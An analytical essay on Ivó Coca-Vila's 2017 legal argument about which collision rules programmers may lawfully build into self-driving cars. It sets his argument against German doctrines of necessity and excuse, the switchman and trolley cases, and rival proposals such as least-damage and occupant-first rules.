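# Ivó Coca-Vila on programming a car's collision choices in advance and the human driver's emergency decision

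## The law on drivers in emergencies, and how the question reached programmers by 2016

Criminal law has old rules for people who harm one person in order to save another. Lawyers worked them out for sailors, railwaymen and drivers in sudden danger. The makers of a self-driving car face the same conflict earlier, because they have to decide in advance what the car will do when it can no longer avoid harming someone. The instruction they write is a pre-set collision rule, which some writers call a crash algorithm.

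Suppose a child runs into the road, and a driver swerves right without thinking and kills a cyclist at the kerb. Now suppose a self-driving car makes the same swerve because a programmer wrote it into the software four years earlier. In both cases the child is safe and the cyclist dies. A court has several ways of sparing the driver, but it is much less clear that any of them applies to the programmer.

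The Spanish criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila asked which collision rules a programmer may lawfully write in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (2017). He received his doctorate from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 2015 and moved to the University of Freiburg in 2016, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, where he later worked. The article draws throughout on his 2016 book, *La colisión de deberes*, about conflicts of duties, where a person can meet one obligation only by breaking another.

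### Reflex, justification and excuse

The driver's simplest defence is that there was no act. Criminal law punishes conduct that a person controls, which excludes an involuntary jerk of the arms. Coca-Vila speaks of a "purely instinctive and uncontrollable reaction". This defence covers only a driver who turned the wheel before registering what was happening. A driver who saw the cyclist, had a moment to choose and chose the kerb has acted, and needs a different defence.

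That defence may be a justification, which makes the harmful act lawful. Self-defence is a familiar justification, but German law allows it only against an unlawful attack, and a cyclist at the kerb is not attacking anyone. The driver has to rely on necessity instead, which the German code splits between two sections. Section 34, in the official English translation of the *German Criminal Code* on Gesetze im Internet, requires a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, and no other way of averting it. The interest saved must "substantially outweigh" the interest harmed, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger.

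Coca-Vila gives examples of what passes this test. A hiker who would otherwise freeze to death may pull down a mountain hut, because life outweighs property. A driver taking a critically ill patient to hospital may break the speed limit as long as this puts nobody in specific danger. The patient's life then outweighs the general interest in road safety. German lawyers use the term "aggressive necessity" for shifting a danger onto an uninvolved person, and the high threshold in section 34 protects that person. A driver with a child on one side and a cyclist on the other cannot meet that threshold, because neither life substantially outweighs the other.

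That leaves an excuse, which means the act stays unlawful but the law does not blame the person who did it. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from themselves, a relative or another person close to them. Universität Trier's teaching sheet *Übersicht entschuldigender Notstand, § 35 StGB* explains that the section has the same structure as section 34, but nobody weighs the interests against each other. To make up for that, the list of protected interests is closed, and it does not include honour or property. Kunovic, Wache and Degen (2025), in *Übersicht*, explain to Freiburg students that the section is based on the idea that a person in such an exceptional state of motivation cannot be expected to obey the law.

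So section 35 can excuse the driver for hitting the cyclist if the child in the road is his own daughter, but not if she is a stranger. It also doesn't normally excuse a driver who caused the danger, or anyone whose special legal position obliges them to accept it. A court may still reduce the sentence of the driver who caused the danger, but not of the person with the special obligation.

Whether the ground is justification or excuse hardly matters to the driver on trial, who goes unpunished either way, but it matters a good deal to other people. Section 32 permits self-defence against an unlawful attack, so the cyclist may resist a driver who has only an excuse, but not a justified driver, who is acting lawfully. Under sections 26 and 27, anyone who intentionally abets or aids another person's intentional unlawful act is punishable, and under section 29 each participant answers for their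 own guilt. A passenger who urged the father on but had no tie to the daughter would therefore get no benefit from the father's excuse. Because excuses are personal, they are a poor basis for a rule that one person writes, a company installs in thousands of cars and strangers then use.

Anglo-American case law, like German law, distinguishes justification from excuse. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017) starts from this distinction and considers what justification and excuse could each contribute to the programming of cars.

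### Welzel's switchman

The standard example of an act that is unlawful but excused is a railway case. Hans Welzel, a German criminal lawyer, published it in 1951, refining a case that Karl Engisch had described in 1930. A single goods wagon is racing down into a valley towards a passenger train. If it stays on its track, it will hit the train and kill many people. A railway official sees it coming and, at the last minute, switches it onto the only side track, where workers are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as the official foresaw.

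In *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0", 2019), Wörner applies the code to the official's conduct step by step. The official killed three people, so his conduct fits the offence in section 212. He cannot claim self-defence because there was no attack. He meets two conditions of section 34, since the passengers were in present danger and the side track was the only place to send the wagon. But the section 34 defence fails when the lives are weighed. Almost all German lawyers hold that a court may not rank lives by whose they are or add them up, so fifty passengers do not outweigh three workers. Wörner ties this no-summing rule to the guarantee of human dignity in the first article of the German constitution.

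Section 35 does not excuse the official, because the passengers are strangers to the official. German courts and scholars therefore recognise a further excuse that is not in the code. It applies to someone caught in a tragic situation with no way out, who has no other excuse and breaks the law to protect others from a serious danger to life, limb or liberty. Hefendehl's *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)* lists it with section 35 among the recognised excuses. On his account, an excuse reduces both the wrong and the guilt so far that what remains no longer seems to deserve punishment.

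Wörner concedes that this unwritten excuse is hard to reconcile with section 35, which the legislature confined to people saving themselves or those close to them. Nor can someone who culpably created the danger rely on the excuse. In an example Wörner takes from the criminal lawyer Armin Engländer, a driver who can no longer stop because they were going far too fast loses it.

If the official had left the switch alone, the passengers would have died and he would have acted lawfully. According to Wörner, this holds even if his post obliged him to protect them, because the law cannot demand that he sacrifice uninvolved workers to do it. The result follows from section 34, which permits active interference with an uninvolved person only where the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and lawyers still dispute the solution.

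The plank of Carneades is a much older case, named after an ancient Greek philosopher. A shipwrecked sailor saves himself by killing his companion on a plank that can carry only one of them. Section 35 applies more readily to him than to the switchman because he saves his own life, but it would only excuse the killing, which would remain unlawful.

Wörner notes that Josef Kohler published a case about a car driver in 1915, similar to Welzel's but structured differently. For the next hundred years, the driver in these cases was always a human in the middle of an emergency.

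### Self-driving cars before 2017

In the mid-2010s it looked as if that would change within a few years. Coca-Vila's article opens with forecasts that the main manufacturers agreed on, that people would be able to buy fully autonomous cars by 2020 at the latest. The cars were expected to drive themselves on motorways from that year and on main roads and in cities from 2030, and accidents were expected to fall by 90 per cent. Bailey, in *The moral case for self-driving cars*, reported similar promises from Tesla, Nissan and Google, and a prediction by engineers that three quarters of cars would be self-driving by 2040.

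The first of these dates proved too early. In 2019 Wörner still described the fully autonomous car as something to come, and German law then allowed automation only if a driver could override it. Germany passed its Autonomous Driving Act in the summer of 2021 (Kirchmair 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*). The accident that drew public attention to criminal responsibility in 2016 involved no choice between victims. A Tesla's driver-assistance software misclassified a white lorry trailer as a billboard hanging above the road, the car tried to pass underneath, and its driver died.

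Still, the forecasts gave lawyers and philosophers a reason to think about the dilemma cases before the cars arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* describes a hypothetical lawsuit in 2034, after a driverless car has hit a pedestrian. There was no time to brake, but the car's sensor data show that it could have swerved across the double yellow line into an empty driverless vehicle. The family sues the manufacturer, and their lawyer asks the lead software designer, "Why didn't the car swerve?" Nobody faces prison in this civil claim, but a programmer cannot answer the question by pointing to a reflex.

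By 2016 there were two main proposals for what the software should do. One was to protect the people inside the car. Nick Belay, in a 2015 law journal article that Coca-Vila quotes, wanted every self-driving car to put its passengers' interests above everything else, arguing that self-preservation is "both ethically neutral and societally accepted". The commercial argument was that few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them to save three children, and that if the cars did not sell, the promised fall in road deaths would never come. *Amoral Machines* (2017) reports that Christoph von Hugo, an executive at Mercedes, implied in October 2016 that the company's future cars would save the driver and passengers even if pedestrians died as a result.

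The commercial argument is serious, because a safer car saves lives only if people buy it. Belay's legal position is weaker than it sounds. Society accepts that people in mortal danger will put their own lives first, and section 35 reflects this in German law, but only as an excuse. A driver who steers onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian to save himself has still acted unlawfully; at most, the court will not blame him. Belay's proposal would turn conduct that the law excuses in a frightened individual into the standard for every car.

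The other proposal was to do the least damage. Its defenders, according to Coca-Vila, were the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf and the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose 2016 article argued for a mandatory ethics setting. One argument, which Coca-Vila takes from Hilgendorf, is that a dilemma involving a self-driving car should follow the same principle as a conflict between human beings, and many lawyers understand that principle as choosing the lesser evil. Others added that a computer can instantly do calculations that a person in an emergency has neither the time nor the capacity to do.

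In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin examined a programme of this type, which would weigh possible victims against each other to limit the number and severity of injuries. They discuss difficulties including who should make the decision and whether the programme uses the victims as mere instruments, raises the risk for particular groups, or rewards the wrong behaviour.

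For a German court, the consistency argument also counts against the least-damage principle. If cars must follow the law that applies between human beings, they must also follow the switchman case, in which the official who chose the smaller number of deaths acted unlawfully. The least-damage principle is workable when the choice is between a dented door and a broken leg. But when there are lives on both sides, it conflicts with the no-summing rule, and its defenders must either give up that rule or show why it does not apply to software.

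Much of this debate took its examples from the trolley problem, the philosophers' counterpart to Welzel's case, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids examined the comparison with the trolley problem in a 2016 article on accident algorithms. Coca-Vila cites them when he writes that no self-driving car will ever be entirely free of accident risk, and that a car able to add up and compare harms without error was still far from reality.

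The second point is that Welzel's official at the railway switch knows that the three workers will die, whereas an autonomous vehicle works with probabilities. According to Hochschule Osnabrück's *Ethik autonomes Fahren IV Wie autonome Fahrzeuge wirklich entscheiden* (2019), the vehicle never has complete information about its surroundings. It calculates these probabilities with mathematical models that must limit their use of computing power while still giving good enough results. A rule such as "hit the one and spare the five" therefore has to be restated in terms of likelihoods before a car can follow it. Section 34 leaves some room for this, because the weighing includes the degree of danger facing each interest. The no-summing rule does not cover how to compare a small risk to one person with a large risk to another.

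At a conference in Munich in May 2016, the Würzburg criminal lawyer Frank Peter Schuster (2016), in *Das Dilemma-Problem*, pointed out that the programmer writes for a danger that may arise someday, among people nobody can yet identify. He ended by asking whether the law can attribute the deaths to the programmer at all if favouring larger groups is in everyone's interest beforehand.

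## What deciding in advance changes, in the 2017 article

Coca-Vila's article appeared in January 2017, seven months after Schuster's talk in Munich. Like Schuster, Coca-Vila thinks it matters that the programmer decides in advance and for strangers. He sets out the differences between programmer and driver mainly in his introduction, and concludes from them that lawyers must say openly which outcome is lawful. To identify it, he uses the justifications that already apply to people.

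### The programmer has no reflex to plead

A court can acquit a driver after a fatal swerve without deciding whether the swerve was right, by finding that the driver acted by reflex or had an excuse. Coca-Vila calls these findings "evasive solutions", which keep the legal system from "dirtying its hands" by declaring a death lawful.

Neither answer works for an instruction written in advance, because the person who wrote it was not acting by reflex and was not in danger. The instruction will also apply in every car that runs the software, so a reason for not punishing one unlucky person is not enough. Coca-Vila wants a clearly defined rule that is generally valid for the dilemmas that may arise.

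A longer version of Schuster's talk, published in Hilgendorf (2017), *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, explains that the excuses fail because the programmer, the developer and the management feel none of the acute mental pressure on which an excuse partly rests. Schuster also doubts that car makers will want to rely on one. Suarez (2022), in *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho Penal*, quotes the criminal lawyer Luis Greco as saying that the programmer is at a comfortable distance from the accident. Greco adds that relying on an excuse would amount to admitting that distributing self-driving cars is unlawful, which would create problems under the rules on self-defence and on accomplices.

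Coca-Vila also rejects three ways of avoiding a decision: treating such conflicts as outside the law, letting each company or car owner settle them as they like, and banning the cars. He opposes a ban because the cars are expected to reduce accidents drastically, and he does not think reluctance to write rules for tragic cases justifies giving up that benefit.

Schuster sees a further difference in that the programmer cannot avoid acting, though Coca-Vila's argument does not depend on this. Welzel's railway official could leave the switch alone, and German lawyers treat killing someone as worse than failing to save someone. For the programmer, an instruction to brake without steering is as much an act as an instruction to swerve, and on a bend it isn't even clear what "straight ahead" means. So the programmer faces several prohibitions at once, like someone pushed forward by a crowd who must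 tread on one of two people lying on the ground. Unlike that person, the programmer can stop working on such software, but according to Schuster this would leave the number of road deaths unchanged, and Germany had 3,475 in 2015.

Coca-Vila thinks the distinction between acting and omitting does not decide these conflicts, even when a human is driving. A mother who starves her child, he points out, is as responsible as one who strangles it. Schuster thinks the distinction applies to the railway official but not to the programmer, whereas Coca-Vila thinks it is a poor guide for both.

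### The same justifications for car and driver

Since excuses are ruled out, Coca-Vila relies only on justifications, which he applies to the car much as he would to a person. He derives them from two principles. Under autonomy, each person bears the results of their own sphere of freedom, including bad luck. Under solidarity, each person must tolerate some harm to help others, within narrow limits. A car may shift a danger onto someone only where these principles would allow a person to do so. How the principles apply to his five test dilemmas depends on who must bear a harm by default, but he rejects the two main proposals others had made on the basis of the principles alone.

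Coca-Vila rejects Belay's proposal that a car should always protect its occupant, because wanting to survive does not make it lawful to kill. A pedestrian on the pavement keeps the same rights however badly a passenger wants to live. He adds that the rule contradicts itself once every car follows it. If two cars are heading for each other and each is programmed to save its own passenger whatever happens to anyone else, no solution can satisfy both.

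Coca-Vila responds to the commercial argument, that nobody will buy a car that might sacrifice them, by saying that the legislature should decide how cars behave in a collision. Its rules need not be utilitarian, so buyers would no longer have to fear a car that kills them for the benefit of society. This only partly answers the argument, because under his own rules a passenger whose brakes fail must die if the only escape is to mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. A buyer worried about being sacrificed may not care whether the reason is social utility or the pedestrian's rights. Legislation would, however, stop manufacturers from competing for customers by offering cars that do more to protect their passengers at other people's expense.

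Coca-Vila's first objection to least damage is that it is unclear what to count on each side, or how to convert different kinds of harm into a common unit. If weighing interests yields only loose guidelines, as some authors concede, it cannot help a programmer whose software needs a definite answer. This objection also counts against his own position, because Section 34 requires weighing too, several of his solutions depend on it, and he admits that a mathematical treatment of the factors would be "wishful thinking".

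Coca-Vila's argument from existing law is stronger. He agrees with Hilgendorf that cars should follow the principle that governs conflicts between people, but denies that this principle is the lesser evil. If the law aimed only to minimise total loss, it would not let owners destroy their own property on a whim, give the victim of an attack an almost unlimited right to fight back, or punish intentional crimes more severely than negligent ones even when the damage is the same.

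Coca-Vila thinks the least-damage principle confuses one person with many. Someone who would rather lose a car than suffer a serious injury is making a sensible trade, because the gain and the loss fall on the same person. If one person would lose the car and another would be injured, nobody enjoys the net gain. The law may still make the owner give up the car to save a stranger's life, but Coca-Vila attributes this to solidarity, under which people owe one another minor sacrifices when something much weightier is at stake, but not their lives.

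The no-summing rule follows from this. In one of his dilemmas, a car must hit either ten young adults who have run recklessly into the road or an elderly cyclist at the side of it. Coca-Vila asks why the cyclist's right to defend himself should depend on how many people caused the danger. In his view, one life is worth the same as a hundred. He also applies the rule to smaller harms. A drowning swimmer does not lose the claim to rescue because a thousand bathers want protection from jellyfish stings. A lifeguard who can reach either two swimmers or one may choose freely, because the lone swimmer's position is the same whether one other person needs rescue or two.

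The rule allows the weighing to take differences in risk into account. An elderly person's life counts the same as a young athlete's, but an impact that would kill the elderly person might not kill the athlete.

In a footnote, Coca-Vila also rejects the idea that cars might learn what to do from how people drive. He argues that a car should solve the conflict as fairly as possible, and that what people do or want to do is often irrational. Such a car might learn, for instance, to save its passenger by driving onto the pavement, which German law at best excuses. His argument is also a reason not to base the rules on opinion surveys. Schuster, in Hilgendorf's volume, cites six studies with 1,928 participants, who generally approved of saving the larger number. For Coca-Vila, that is evidence of what people want, not of what the law may do to the person who dies.

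### Unknown victims and everyone's interest

The programmer does not know who the victims will be, or even whether the conflict will ever happen, whereas the shipwrecked sailor on Carneades' plank can see the companion he is about to drown. This difference is the hardest to reconcile with the no-summing rule. Coca-Vila says the programmer's lack of knowledge "promotes the opportunity of legitimising solutions", but he does not explain how, and none of his five solutions uses it as a premise.

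Schuster takes the thought much further. The workers on Welzel's side track had a secure legal position because they were standing where no train was due. When a programmer writes the software, nobody yet has such a position. Anyone could turn out to be the lone pedestrian the car hits or a member of the group it spares. If cars spare larger groups, fewer people die and each person's risk falls. Schuster concludes that, judged in advance, such a rule is better for every member of society, as long as it also rewards people who obey the traffic rules.

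In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had considered whether a programme that minimises damage uses its victims as mere instruments. According to Schuster, they answer that each person is both a means and an end of the rule. They compare the rule to a vaccination campaign, which protects people against a disease although the vaccine may seriously harm a few of them.

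Schuster agrees that nobody may kill a healthy person to save five patients with that person's organs. He thinks the traffic rule is different because everyone benefits from it, but he does not resolve a difficulty with this argument. If people adopted an organ rule before anyone knew who would fall ill, it too could lower everyone's risk of dying. So a lower risk for all cannot be a sufficient justification, or it would permit the killing that Schuster rules out. He could say that road users are already exposed to the danger and the healthy person is not. But then the exposure would justify the rule, and he would have to explain why people lose their protection against summing when they are exposed to traffic.

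Coca-Vila's best reply comes from a later article on the pandemic, *Triaje y colisión de deberes jurídico-penal* (Coca Vila, 2021), which discusses doctors who have more patients than ventilators. The criminal lawyer Elisa Hoven had defended saving as many people as possible by appealing to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Coca-Vila objects that the law has to justify its decision to the actual patient who will die. He says Hoven does not explain why maximising the number saved would be the rational choice, or why a choice in an invented situation should bind real people whom it deprives of their most basic rights. He had already asked in 2017 for rules that can be legitimised "first of all" with the victim in mind.

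The 2021 article also distinguishes general planning from individual treatment decisions. Coca-Vila acknowledges it is widely accepted that planners distributing medical resources may aim to save the most lives. It does not follow that a doctor may apply the same reasoning to two particular patients.

A pre-set collision rule resembles planning when it is written and a doctor's choice when the car steers. Schuster prefers the comparison with planning, and points to donor livers. In 2015 there were 1,233 seriously ill people on the waiting list and 730 livers, and nobody would think of prosecuting the committee that wrote the allocation guidelines. Coca-Vila gives no weight to the distinction between acts and omissions, so he cannot simply answer that withholding a liver is an omission and steering a car is an act. He can answer that the instruction harms nobody until a car carries it out,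 and that by then an identifiable person has a claim not to be killed. Telling that person that the rule had once been a good bet gives them little reason to accept being killed.

On this reading, Coca-Vila can use anonymity and still refuse Schuster's step. Because the programmer doesn't know the victims, nobody can accuse the programmer of sparing a friend or targeting an enemy, and even the eventual victim can see the value of that. Anonymity makes the rule impartial, but impartiality is no reason to add up lives. This is a narrower use of anonymity than he seems to promise in his introduction, though it is probably the only one his theory allows.

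### Drawing lots, and what it costs

Sometimes the justifications do not settle the choice, because both sides have equal claims and are equally involved in the danger. A father who can save only one of his two drowning children may then choose either. Coca Vila says that drawing lots is an especially neutral way for a doctor to choose between two patients, but that a doctor who simply picks one also acts lawfully.

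Coca-Vila is stricter about the car than about the driver, and here deciding in advance changes the result. A car can always draw lots, which a driver may have no time to do. If the programmer or the owner chose, a racist or sexist preference could determine who dies. The car also carries out the result automatically, so nobody can tamper with it. Coca-Vila therefore wants the car to decide purely at random. He knows the objection that life and death are too serious for a game of chance, but he sees no better method when there is no reason to prefer either side and the car must do something.

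Schuster objects that a computer needs some outside physical process to produce a truly random number, and that the result would resemble a human driver's unpredictable reaction without being any better. The first objection is a matter of engineering. The second overlooks that Coca-Vila wants the draw to give everyone involved an equal chance, which a startled driver's swerve does not guarantee.

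In another footnote, Coca-Vila considers a car that can save two pedestrians by sacrificing one motorcyclist. Some philosophers, including John Broome and Jens Timmermann, favour a weighted lottery, which here would give the pair a 2/3 chance of being saved. Coca-Vila sees no obligation to weight the lottery and prefers equal odds for the two sides.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not from Coca-Vila's article, illustrates what is at stake. Suppose that everyone on the losing side dies, and that a person looking ahead is equally likely to be any of the three.

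| Rule | Motorcyclist's risk of death | Each pedestrian's risk | Risk for someone who could be any of the three | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Equal draw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Pair saved with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The 4/9 chance of dying is the sum of 2/9 from the 1/3 chance of being the motorcyclist, who dies with probability 2/3, and 2/9 from the 2/3 chance of being a pedestrian, who dies with probability 1/3.

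The equal draw is the worst of the three options when judged in advance. In 600 such collisions, about 900 people would die under it, compared with 600 if cars always saved the pair and 800 under the weighted lottery. Schuster's argument is strong because those are a lot of extra deaths to accept for the sake of a principle.

The figures depend on people having no idea which position they will be in, but someone who rides a motorcycle alone every day can make a fair guess. If that person would be the motorcyclist in more than half of such collisions, always saving the pair is worse for them than an equal draw. The rule that is best on average is then not in everyone's interest, even beforehand. In the triage article, Coca Vila refers to a similar objection by the criminal lawyer Tonio Walter, that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can discriminate against minorities.

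Coca-Vila favors the equal draw because it is the only one of the three rules that gives each person the same chance of survival, as the table's separate figures for the motorcyclist and each pedestrian show. Under the weighted lottery, the motorcyclist's chance drops to 1/3 merely because the other two happen to be together, and Coca-Vila can think of no reason that would justify this to the motorcyclist. He cites the philosopher John Taurek as taking a similar view.

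Coca-Vila weakens his case for an equal draw when he adds that any rational agent would agree to a random procedure. A rational agent who might be any of the three people would prefer a rule that saves the two pedestrians, which carries a 1/3 risk, to an equal draw, which carries a 1/2 risk. People who already know their positions would not agree either, since the pedestrians would demand better odds than the motorcyclist could accept. The equal draw therefore has to be justified by equality between the people in the collision, not by what they would have agreed to.

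Even then, the weighted lottery has a good defence. Each of the three gets one ticket, and the car saves both pedestrians if either of their tickets is drawn. This treats the motorcyclist the same as the others and does not add the pedestrians' lives together. They have a better chance only because one rescue saves them both. Coca-Vila does not answer this defence in his footnote. The no-summing rule gives him a reason not to save the larger group automatically, but it does not settle which lottery the car should use.

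## Which collision rules may be set in advance, and what counts as foreseeable

Coca-Vila resolves only one of his article's five test dilemmas by lottery. In the other four, he thinks the justifications already show who has the better claim, so the programmer has no choice to make. He leaves aside whether the technology could carry out his solutions, and he assumes that the potential victims have no special relationship, such as father and child.

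### The pavement and the careless pedestrians

In the simplest dilemma, a car's brakes fail and it can save its sole occupant only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian. Coca-Vila starts from the Roman private law maxim *casum sentit dominus*, under which the owner of a thing bears its accidental loss. In criminal law, the "dominus" is the person who must suffer a misfortune unless there is a legal ground for shifting it to someone else, and here that person is the occupant.

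The occupant could shift the danger onto someone who was fully responsible for it (self-defence) or partly responsible for it (defensive necessity). But the pedestrian had nothing to do with the brakes and was not taking part in road traffic. The only remaining justification is aggressive necessity, which fails because one life does not substantially outweigh another. A programmer may therefore never write a rule that saves the occupant by shifting the danger onto the pedestrian, even though the occupant has done nothing to deserve it. Coca-Vila adds in a footnote that people who travel by car freely choose a hazardous activity and must accept its consequences. This is debatable for someone who merely sits in a driverless car, but the result does not depend on it.

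Responsibility matters more in the dilemma of the ten reckless young adults and the elderly cyclist. The car has already swerved towards the hard shoulder when its sensors detect the cyclist there, who will almost certainly die if it stays on course. The passenger is safe either way. The young people caused the danger, but only through negligence, so Coca-Vila applies defensive necessity instead of self-defence. Under that rule, the people who caused the danger must bear the harm unless it would be far greater than the harm averted. Coca-Vila does not add lives together, so he compares one life with one life and concludes that the car must turn towards the young people.

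If the cyclist faced only a broken arm, the same rule would protect the young people, since death is far worse. When lives are at stake on both sides, the rule protects the cyclist because the young people were careless.

Coca-Vila treats all ten people as equally careless, but a real group may not be. One of them might have run out only to pull a friend back. Coca-Vila wants a solution he can justify to each victim separately, so he would need a different argument for that person, and he does not give one.

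### Finding the default bearer of the harm

In the next dilemma it is less obvious whom the danger threatens. A passenger will die unless the car enters an emergency braking lane, a stretch of sand where vehicles with failed brakes can stop. Two children are playing in the sand, and the car will certainly kill them if it enters. According to Coca-Vila, the prevailing view in continental Europe would treat this case like the one on the pavement and require the car to stay out, because the passenger is in danger and the children are uninvolved. He concludes instead that the car must enter the lane.

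His reason is that the children are the default bearers of the harm. Lawyers usually find the default bearer by asking whom the danger would strike if events took their natural course. Coca-Vila uses the example of a runaway lorry to show where this test goes wrong. The lorry is rolling downhill towards a man parking his SUV, and two children are playing ball in the road behind him. The man sees both the lorry and the children and accelerates out of the way, and the lorry kills the children. If he had stayed, he and the lorry driver would have been seriously injured, but nobody would have died.

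If the natural course of events were decisive, the man in the SUV would have shifted his misfortune onto two uninvolved children and committed a double homicide. Coca-Vila finds that unacceptable. The case is harder than he allows, because two children died so that the man could escape what was only an injury. Another article by Coca-Vila from the same year, Coca Vila (2017), in *La colisión entre razones de obligación en Derecho penal*, gives an easier version in which the driver moves the car to save his own life. It also describes a hiker who steps out of the path of a falling boulder, which then hits someone else. English-speaking philosophers call this "ducking harm". A person at the back of a queue may step out of a gunman's line of fire even though the bullet will hit the next person, but may not grab that person as a shield.

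To explain such cases, Coca-Vila identifies the default bearer in three stages:

1. The law establishes what injury the danger will foreseeably cause.
2. It takes into account what everyone close to the danger may lawfully do, or has to do, and disregards the changes that such expected conduct makes to the course of events.
3. Only then does it decide who must bear the harm by default.

The lorry will foreseeably hit the SUV, but the SUV's driver is free to move his own car, and anyone would expect him to. Once the law allows for that, it treats the children as the ones in the lorry's path from the outset, so the driver has not shifted the danger onto them by moving.

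Coca-Vila uses foreseeability differently from a court in a negligence case, which asks whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm and, if so, counts this against him. Coca-Vila asks what course of events people could expect, including other people's lawful conduct, and foreseeability in this sense can count in the driver's favour. The man in the SUV knew that the children were there, but this does not make his escape unlawful. What the victims foresaw does not matter either. The children in the braking lane may not know what the sand is for, but it is enough that they are in a place where cars with failed brakes predictably stop.

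### The signalman and the contingency plan

Coca-Vila thinks expected conduct is easiest to identify where rules already determine what everyone will do. In his example, for which he cites the German criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs, a signalman follows the railway's contingency plan and switches a train to a side track to prevent a head-on collision. A disoriented passenger on the side track will die. The signalman acts neutrally because he is only carrying out the plan. He does not have to show that the lives he saves outweigh the life he takes, since in law he has not shifted the danger onto anyone.

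Welzel's railway official also diverted a train to save the people on the main line, and on the usual view he acted unlawfully. He had no plan to follow, and his victims were workers doing their job on the side track, whereas the passenger had strayed there. Coca-Vila bases his result on the plan, not on the passenger's mistake. If he is right, a plan can make lawful an act that would be an unlawful killing if improvised, so deciding in advance does more than deprive the programmer of an excuse.

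He applies the same reasoning to a car that enters the braking lane when two children are there. The lane is already set aside for vehicles whose brakes fail, so the car is following an existing plan. The children could require the passenger to bear the harm only if their interests substantially outweighed the passenger's, and two lives do not outweigh one. Coca Vila reaches the same conclusion about human drivers in *La colisión entre razones de obligación*, where he says that a lorry driver whose brakes have failed may steer into the braking lane even after noticing two children there.

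### Could a rule make itself lawful?

This reasoning risks being circular. If expected conduct is neutral, and installing a rule in every car makes the resulting conduct expected, manufacturers could apparently make their own rules lawful. Suppose that for ten years every new car mounts the pavement whenever this will save its occupant. Everyone would come to expect it, so pedestrians would bear by default a danger that now falls on the occupant, and the rule that Coca-Vila forbids would become lawful through use.

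Coca-Vila notes that a plan need not impose a legal duty, as long as people generally expect the conduct. This makes the problem worse, because identical software in every car would create a firmer expectation than any human habit.

In another note, Coca-Vila considers a driver who has lost control in the third lane of a motorway and could cross into the first, which would change who dies. He thinks crossing would be unacceptable because the lanes already partly determine what people can expect, and an unjustified change would be an "ad hoc" reorganisation of the harm. If a car that cannot brake is approaching a group of pedestrians in the road and can steer towards any of them, nothing comparable determines what they can expect, and all of them are default bearers.

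The note rules out a driver's improvised lane change. If the only objection were that the driver had no plan, the same lane change would be acceptable when programmed years in advance.

*La colisión entre razones de obligación* gives a better answer. In it, Coca Vila describes the default bearer as the person towards whom someone may redirect a danger while exercising a prior right in a neutral, non-abusive way. A driver with failed brakes has a better right to the braking lane than the children in it, because the lane exists to stop such vehicles. The children have no right to keep the driver out. In a similar example, the owner of a small car may expel an intruder to shelter from a falling meteorite. A miner, by contrast, may not drag someone out of a one-person refuge to take their place.

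On this version, expectation is not enough, because a manufacturer can make it predictable that cars will mount the pavement but cannot give them a right to be there. The circularity objection therefore fails for the pavement. The article on cars also suggests this version when Coca-Vila calls the SUV driver's freedom to move away a "pre-existing right".

The objection still has some force where nobody has a better right, as with the pedestrians in the road. Suppose every car always spares the larger of two groups, and everyone knows it. People in the smaller group could then expect the harm, and the car would not leave the part of the road it is entitled to use. Their expectation would thus justify following the least-damage principle, which Coca-Vila rejects. To prevent this, he needs a further condition, that the plan must have some purpose other than choosing between victims. The braking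 lane meets this condition because its purpose is to stop runaway vehicles, whoever is in the way. A rule about group size does not meet it. The word "neutral" could include such a condition, but he does not spell it out.

He also does not say who has the authority to write such a plan. He wants the legislature to decide how cars behave in a collision, but a legislature can also change who has a right to which part of the road. His theory implies that a manufacturer's software creates no rights, but it offers much less guidance to a parliament that wants to redistribute them.

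### The rider without a helmet

Coca-Vila relies on lanes again in the dilemma about two motorcyclists. A car in the right-hand lane of a motorway is about to hit a rider from behind, who has no helmet and would die. The car could cross into the second lane and hit another rider, whose helmet and modern protective clothing would limit the harm to mild injuries. The car's occupant is safe either way. Because of the lanes, the harm falls by default on the rider without a helmet, and the helmeted rider is uninvolved.

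Aggressive necessity would normally allow the car to change lanes, because a life substantially outweighs a mild injury. But the rider in danger has broken a rule meant to protect him, and Coca-Vila considers three ways to deal with this.

- The law could ignore the missing helmet. The careless rider would then gain from his carelessness, because if both had worn helmets, both would have faced only slight injuries and the car could not have changed lanes.
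- The law could treat him as if he were wearing one. That would remove the advantage, but it would condemn him to death.
- The law could give him a limited right to help, so that the harm may shift only if the interest saved is vastly greater than the one harmed.

Coca-Vila prefers the limited right. A life is vastly more important than a mild injury, so the car must hit the helmeted rider.

The young people who ran into the road caused the danger. The rider without a helmet only made the consequences of the collision worse, so he keeps some claim to help. Coca-Vila compares him to a mountaineer who sets out without suitable equipment. The mountaineer may pull down a hut to save his life, but not to avoid a moderate risk of minor injury. A climber who ignores the weather forecast and then breaks an ankle in an accidental fall keeps a full right to rescue, because the carelessness had nothing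 to do with the fall.

One might object that this rule encourages people to ride without a helmet. Coca-Vila replies that riding without one remains unlawful and punishable, and that the injured rider can claim compensation from the rider who benefited. He adds that if the helmeted rider would suffer even a broken bone, the car must stay in its lane, although the other rider will die.

That is a harsh place to draw the line, because most broken bones heal and a life seems vastly more important than one of them. The rule also depends heavily on the car predicting the injury before the collision, since the instruction changes from "hit the helmeted rider" to "let the other rider die" somewhere between a bruise and a fracture.

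### Braking, not braking, and the ranking of duties

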